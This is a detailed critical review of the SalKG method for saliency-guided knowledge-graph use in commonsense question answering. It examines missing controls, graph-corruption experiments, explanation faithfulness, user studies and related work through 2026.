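Chan and colleagues write that 5% worked best overall, yet they used 10% in all their experiments. For PathGen on OpenBookQA, 10% is the worst choice by almost ten points. Cutoffs on either side of it score better, so the drop looks more like an accident of training than a trend. Switching from occlusion to gradient labels at the 10% cutoff also raises the score, from 51.60% to 67.87%. All these variants use the graph on every question, so the overfitting account can't explain such large differences between them, though it may explain the smaller shortfalls elsewhere.

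### Where does the gain come from?

Chan and colleagues propose that the gains of SalKG-Coarse and SalKG-Hybrid come from the saliency labels. But the gains might instead come from combining models, which often improves accuracy when the models make different mistakes. The saliency predictor could learn a useful mix from the correct answers alone.

The random controls seem designed to settle this. SalKG-Coarse beat the random coarse control in all 11 settings, which shows that saliency labels are better than random ones. But that control also scored below the simple average of the two models in all 11, so learning to predict random labels apparently did harm, and the comparison doesn't show whether saliency labels are better than no labels.

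The control needed to test this is the same saliency predictor trained on the task loss alone, with the weight $\lambda$ on the saliency loss set to zero. None of the paper's tables includes it. This is the most important gap in the evidence, and running the control would have required no new components.

Some results do favour the labels. With BERT and PathGen on CommonsenseQA, SalKG-Hybrid scored 59.87%, although its two components scored only 53.13% and 54.39%. The random hybrid control had components of about the same quality and scored 55.24%. The gap of more than four points is hard to attribute to harm from the random labels, particularly since the control still beat both of its components.

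But on CODAH, in extra experiments with BERT, SalKG-Hybrid beat the random hybrid control by only 0.12, 0.30 and 0.18 points for the three graph encoders. On OpenBookQA with PathGen, switching to gradient labels improved SalKG-Fine by 16 points but left SalKG-Hybrid at about 70%, so the hybrid seems to have been gaining little from its fine component.

In one test on CommonsenseQA, Chan and colleagues shuffled the graph's relation labels, so that a fact such as (car, UsedFor, driving) might become (car, HasA, driving). With RoBERTa and RN, SalKG-Coarse scored 72.43% on the shuffled graph, down from 73.11% on the intact one but still above the 71.37% that the ordinary graph-augmented model scored with correct labels.

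Ren and his coauthors explain that SalKG-Coarse can ignore the graph when it is unhelpful. But a model that always ignored it would score about 69.65%, like the text-only model. The graph-augmented model with shuffled relations scored 68.95%, and SalKG-Coarse beat the better of these two components by 2.78 points. If the gain came from knowing when ConceptNet's facts are useful, it ought to shrink when shuffling turns most of those facts into nonsense. Yet across the six combinations of encoders, SalKG-Coarse's lead over the better component was 1.5 to 2.9 points with shuffled relations and only 0.5 to 1.7 points on the intact graph.

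Shuffling relations leaves the links between concepts in place, and on a test built from ConceptNet, the existence of a link is itself a clue. When the researchers shuffled the concepts instead, the lead ranged from slightly below zero to 2.2 points. So the links may account for part of the gain, and simply combining the two models may account for another part. The tables don't include a plain average of the two models on scrambled graphs, which would have helped to separate the two effects. Raman, Chan and colleagues had already found that graph-augmented models can keep most of their accuracy on heavily altered graphs (*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, 2020).

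SalKG-Hybrid, by contrast, lost between 2.3 and 7.4 points when the relations were shuffled. With RoBERTa and RN, its accuracy fell from 74.13% to 68.77%, below that of the text-only model. Its larger gains on CommonsenseQA therefore seem to depend on a meaningful graph.

### CommonsenseQA in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the same split and the same text encoder, and scores have risen only slightly. In *VisKG-LM*, Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw the retrieved facts as an image, which a vision model encodes once and stores. With RoBERTa, this method scores 75.2%, about a point above SalKG's best. The paper lists 68.7% for RoBERTa without a graph, 71.0% for RoBERTa given the same facts as plain text, and 74.0% for GreaseLM, a graph-augmented model from 2022.

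Peng and colleagues also tested the effect of corrupting their graphs on a set of medical exam questions. They replaced all the relation labels, deleted all the links, or replaced every concept that wasn't in the question or answer choice, then trained and tested on the corrupted graphs. Their model never lost more than 0.45 points, and GreaseLM was similarly insensitive. Five years after SalKG, it remains unclear how much of a graph encoder's benefit comes from the facts in the graph.

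General-purpose language models have since passed these scores without using a knowledge graph. In February 2026, Wizwand's benchmark tracker, *Multiple Choice Question Answering on CommonsenseQA (CQA)*, listed 85.09% for Qwen3 30B and 78.21% for the much smaller Qwen3 4B. The comparison with SalKG is rough because the splits may differ. Still, the larger model is within four points of the human score of 88.9%, and it is far from the strongest model of 2026. Researchers now use CommonsenseQA mostly as a quick check. *General Decision Models* (2026), for example, includes 200 of its questions in a wider comparison of models such as GPT-6-Sol.

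Adding ConceptNet facts to a larger model's prompt can lower its score. *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) compares ways of giving graph facts to Google's FLAN-T5-XXL. Without a graph or further training, the model scored 76.80% on OpenBookQA. Writing ConceptNet facts into its prompt lowered the score to between 60.00% and 72.80%, depending on how the method chose the facts. Training the model on the questions without a graph raised the score to 88.60% or 89.40%, and the best methods that also trained a graph component reached about 90%. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was an exception in the same comparison, where the score rose from about 66% to 90%.

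SalKG's starting point, that a graph helps on some questions and hurts on others, still applies to models newer than those it was built for. Linders and Tomczak (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, describe the same problem in KAPING, a method that adds graph facts to a language model's prompt. When KAPING retrieves nothing relevant, the model does worse than with no facts at all.

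Picking out the useful facts within a graph may matter less than it once did. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports 30,841 trials with six language models on questions that a graph can answer. Removing the chain of facts leading to the answer greatly reduced accuracy, but with the chain present, the choice of surrounding facts made no measurable difference.

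Graphs still help with knowledge that a model is unlikely to have learned from text. *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) tested language models on questions that combine common sense with facts about obscure people and things. Models that could explore a knowledge graph step by step were substantially more accurate on the questions they answered than models that reasoned from memory.

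## How does the paper join the lab's work on knowledge graphs and on explanations?

Before SalKG, Ren's lab had built several graph-augmented models and offered the models' attention weights as explanations. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues then asked whether such models use a graph the way a person would. A model that relies on the meaning of facts such as (child, AtLocation, classroom) should do worse when those facts become nonsense.

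### Corrupting the graph

Raman and colleagues trained RN and MHGRN with a BERT text encoder, froze them, altered every link in ConceptNet, and tested the models again. For the simple alterations, they swapped relations between random pairs of links, gave each link the relation that a separate model scored as least plausible, rewired links to unconnected concepts, or deleted all but ten links. They also used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a policy that picked implausible relations while keeping the question-answering model accurate.

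| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.41% | 53.41% | 62.00% | 62.00% |
| Original | 56.87% | 57.21% | 66.80% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped | 53.42% | 53.42% | 67.00% | 67.30% |
| Least plausible relations | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Links rewired | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.60% | 67.00% |
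| All but ten links deleted | 52.21% | 51.00% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Relations chosen by the policy | 55.21% | 55.52% | 67.30% | 67.70% |
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.10% | 53.99% | 64.80% | 66.40% |

On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations removed the benefit of the graph, so these models did depend on it. Only the learned policy preserved some of the benefit, a little over half. But the policy was rewarded for the model's accuracy, so it was searching for nonsensical alterations that this model could still use. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model ignores meaning.

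On OpenBookQA, changing the graph made little difference. With only ten links left, the models kept nearly all of their lead over the text-only model. They kept more than half of it even when zeros replaced the graph vector, and that part of the lead can't have come from facts in the graph. This is a difficulty for SalKG, because its coarse labels can attribute such gains to the graph.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN's attention ranked highest, for 30 questions it had answered correctly. The raters scored each path from 0 to 1 on whether it made sense and on whether it was relevant to the question and answer. On CommonsenseQA, paths from the original graph scored 0.360 for making sense and 0.081 for relevance, while paths from the graph the policy had corrupted scored 0.353 and 0.115. On OpenBookQA, corruption lowered the score for making sense from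 0.357 to 0.199, but lowered relevance only from 0.111 to 0.100.

The relevance scores are low partly because the raters saw a path for every answer choice, and a wrong answer may have no relevant path. That doesn't explain the other score, which shows that most of the paths made little sense to the raters even before anyone altered the graph.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

These ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, not its faithfulness. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* (Aglionby and Teufel, 2022) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the facts the model used. A path's faithfulness therefore depends on whether the model relied on it, not on whether it makes sense to a reader. The corruption experiments also raise a doubt about faithfulness, because if a model does equally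 well when a path's relations change, those relations probably weren't the reason for its answer.

Chan and colleagues use a third standard: they judge an explanation by whether training on it improves performance. They take this view from Danish Pruthi and colleagues, who trained a student model to mimic a teacher model with the help of the teacher's explanations. An explanation that helps a student imitate a teacher must contain information about the teacher. But SalKG's models learn to answer correctly, and a label could help with that without revealing how any model works.

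Even by this standard, the fine explanations did badly by themselves, since SalKG-Fine beat the ordinary graph-augmented model in only two of 11 settings.

### The user studies

Chan and colleagues nevertheless ran two studies of plausibility, using RoBERTa with PathGen and questions from the CommonsenseQA training set. In each study, ten people rated how well paths supported the model's answer, from 0 (irrelevant or misleading) to 2 (strong support). The raters also saw the question and the correct answer.

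For coarse explanations, the researchers sampled 23 graphs labeled useful and 23 labeled not useful. A graph can contain hundreds of paths, so they showed raters three random paths from each and averaged the scores. The useful graphs averaged 0.929 and those labeled not useful averaged 0.935. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that three paths may not represent a whole graph.

For fine explanations, they took 25 questions the model had answered correctly and 25 it had answered wrongly. For each question, they picked the paths with the highest, median and lowest saliency scores from the graph for the model's answer.

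| Saliency of path | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.298 | 0.884 | 1.091 |
| Median | 1.320 | 1.124 | 1.222 |
| Lowest | 1.182 | 0.938 | 1.060 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation aligns strongly with human judgment. Their conclusion is fair, but the last column is the wrong evidence for it. The raters scored how well a path supports the *model's* answer, while saliency measures how far it moves the model towards the *correct* answer. When the model is wrong, the path with the highest saliency lowers the probability of the model's answer the most, so a rater who agreed with the saliency score would give that path a low mark.

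So if the researchers used the score as they define it, agreement would mean higher ratings for the most salient path on correct predictions and lower ratings on wrong ones. The ratings for the most and least salient paths do differ in this way, by 0.12 and 0.05 points. But these differences are small next to standard deviations of more than 0.7, and the median path was rated highest in both columns, which agreement would not produce. There may be some agreement, but not much.

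An example from the paper's appendix shows the difficulty. The question is what you feel for someone when you comfort a friend, and the graph belongs to the wrong choice "feeling bad". The path marked useful runs from "comfort" to "feel" through an unnamed concept that is an antonym of both. Someone who said this path doesn't support "feeling bad" would be agreeing with the label. The unnamed concept is another problem. PathGen ignores the middle concept of a two-link path, and Chan and colleagues print a placeholder for it. If the raters saw the placeholder too, they were judging incomplete facts.

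The raters also disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for the coarse study and 0.13 for the fine one. Raman and colleagues had earlier found a kappa of 0.19.

Chan and colleagues reply that they never claimed their explanations were plausible, only that training on them improves accuracy. They add that when people can hardly agree on what is useful, human judgment may not be the best measure of an explanation. The first point is right, and the accuracy results don't depend on the raters' opinions. The second is less convincing, because such low agreement could equally mean that the rating task was confusing. Ratings this noisy would also make alignment hard to detect even if it existed.

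Aglionby and Teufel point out that an implausible explanation, if it is faithful, can show a developer that something in the model may need fixing. SalKG instead trains the next model on it. If the original model reached correct answers through some quirk of ConceptNet, SalKG would pass the quirk on, and the next model might well score higher on CommonsenseQA as a result, because that dataset comes from ConceptNet.

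### Evidence from outside the lab

Counting links may be one such quirk. Kuan Wang, then an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and four coauthors investigated it in *GNN is a Counter?*. They first pruned graph networks, including MHGRN, to find which parts were unnecessary. They could remove nearly all of the initial node vectors, which represent what the concepts mean, without losing accuracy.

They then built a much simpler model. It gives each link a single number based on its relation and on the types of its two ends, such as whether a concept comes from the question or the answer. It sums these numbers across the graph and adds the total to the text model's score. The graph part has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 547,000 in MHGRN. With RoBERTa on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, this model scored 74.48%, while the published figures were 71.11% for MHGRN and 69.08% for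 RN. An even simpler version, which counts each type of link and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 74.13%, the same as SalKG's best score in its main experiments on that split.

A simple model that matches a complicated one doesn't prove that the complicated one works the same way. The pruning result doesn't prove it either, since the pruned networks learned to do without the node vectors during training. But these results weaken the natural reading of SalKG's fine explanations. A person who sees "market" labeled as a useful node thinks of what a market is, while the model may have needed only one more link between the question and the answer.

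In the same paper, two training runs of the counter were both correct on only 69% of questions, although the counter's average accuracy was above 74%. So on around 11% of questions, one run was right and the other wrong, with no change to the model or the graph. SalKG's coarse labels compare separately trained models, so they presumably reflect some of this randomness.

Aglionby and Teufel have a more basic objection. In models like MHGRN, the text encoder also processes the question, and its output feeds directly into the final score. An explanation that lists only parts of the graph is therefore necessarily incomplete.

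To estimate how much the graph contributes, they gave each question a graph retrieved for a different question and retrained the models with ten random seeds. MHGRN scored 69.07% on CommonsenseQA with the wrong graphs and 69.71% with the right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. They then removed the direct connection from the text encoder to the final score. MHGRN's accuracy with the right graphs fell to 24.66%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

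The shuffling result seems to conflict with the lab's own corruption experiment, in which MHGRN lost its whole advantage on CommonsenseQA. The results probably differ because Raman and colleagues corrupted the graph after training, when the model already depended on it, whereas Aglionby and Teufel trained their models on irrelevant graphs, so the models could learn to rely on the text. Their MHGRN's score also had little room to fall, because RoBERTa scores about 69% on this test without a graph. Their experiment therefore shows that MHGRN can do well without useful facts, but not that it ignores them when it has them.

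Their argument about incompleteness doesn't depend on this experiment, and it applies to SalKG because the fine labels describe only the graph, while every version of SalKG keeps the direct route from the text encoder. SalKG-Coarse is more informative in one respect, because its mixing weight is part of the calculation and so accurately measures how much each of the two models counted. But the graph-augmented model also has a text encoder, so a weight of 0.9 on that model doesn't mean that ConceptNet supplied 90% of the answer.

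Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, measured the gap differently. They disconnected the text encoder from trained models, without retraining, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. MHGRN's answer stayed the same on 51.0% of CommonsenseQA test questions and 73.0% of OpenBookQA test questions. An explanation drawn from the graph encoder would therefore describe a component that, when used alone, often gives a different answer from the full model.

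Like SalKG, their remedy adds a second penalty during training, in this case for differences between the predictions of the full model and those of the disconnected one. Agreement rose to 95.0% and 97.4%, while MHGRN's accuracy hardly changed, going from 71.1% to 71.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 67.4% to 66.6% on OpenBookQA.

That is hard to reconcile with the 24.66% that Aglionby and Teufel got after cutting the text connection. One possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues' node features, as they describe them, come from the question and answer after RoBERTa has processed them. The graph encoder may then still receive much of what the text encoder computed, and high agreement would not show that facts from the graph determined the answer. Neither team tested SalKG. Its saliency loss trains SalKG-Fine to attend to particular nodes, but does not require the graph encoder to agree with the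 full model.

Researchers still explain graph-based answers by deleting parts of the graph. In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) remove nodes or links from the graph given to a language model and measure how much the meaning of its answer changes. They compare each new answer with the model's original one, whereas SalKG measures against the correct answer, so their scores are better suited to explaining what a model did. To evaluate the explanations, however, they use similarity to the model's answer as a stand-in for human judgment, treating the most similar parts of the graph as the relevant ones. A fact can resemble an answer without having influenced it.

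### Explanations for models and for people

Ren says his lab is interested in making models transparent enough for users to trust and in having them learn from human explanations and instructions. USC ISI's *Xiang Ren* describes his methods as "human-centered and label-efficient". SalKG is label-efficient, because a trained model produces the explanations and nobody has to write any, but it is less clearly human-centered. Chan and colleagues hoped to later let people give feedback on which parts of the graph matter.

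Their statement on societal impact is similarly practical. They expect better generalization and less need for labeled data, and they acknowledge that the method requires more computation. They don't discuss transparency, user trust or risks from AI.

The lab has continued to use explanations to improve models. For *CAVE* (Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), researchers generated written explanations of whether two documents have the same author, kept those consistent with the correct label, and trained a small language model on them. SalKG coauthor Soumya Sanyal returned to mixing models in *Mixing Inference-time Experts for Enhancing LLM Reasoning* (Sanyal, Xiao and Ren, 2025). The method combines models specialized in commonsense and in logical entailment and sets their proportions for each input, much as SalKG-Coarse does. It beat existing methods on three test sets, including CommonsenseQA.

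Other recent work from the lab tests explanations on people. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, collected 13,400 "why" questions and had GPT-4 write answers for elementary school, high school and graduate school readers. Raters acting as teachers found that the answers matched the intended level only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations laypeople put together. People rating the explanations as learners also judged GPT-4's 20% less suited to their needs on average.

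Trust can also be misplaced. In *REL-A.I.* (2025), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran nine studies with 450 participants and found that people relied 30% more on answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!". A polite opening doesn't make an answer more accurate, so a method that only increases trust may leave users worse off.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Believing without Seeing*, therefore asked people to judge whether a model's answer to a question about an image was correct. Participants saw the answer and the model's explanation, but not the image. When they also saw scores for how well the explanation fit the image and how well it ruled out other answers, their accuracy improved by 11.1%, and they were 15.4% less likely to believe a wrong answer.

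SalKG's user studies could not have measured this. The raters did rate paths behind correct predictions higher than paths behind wrong ones, but they already knew the correct answer.
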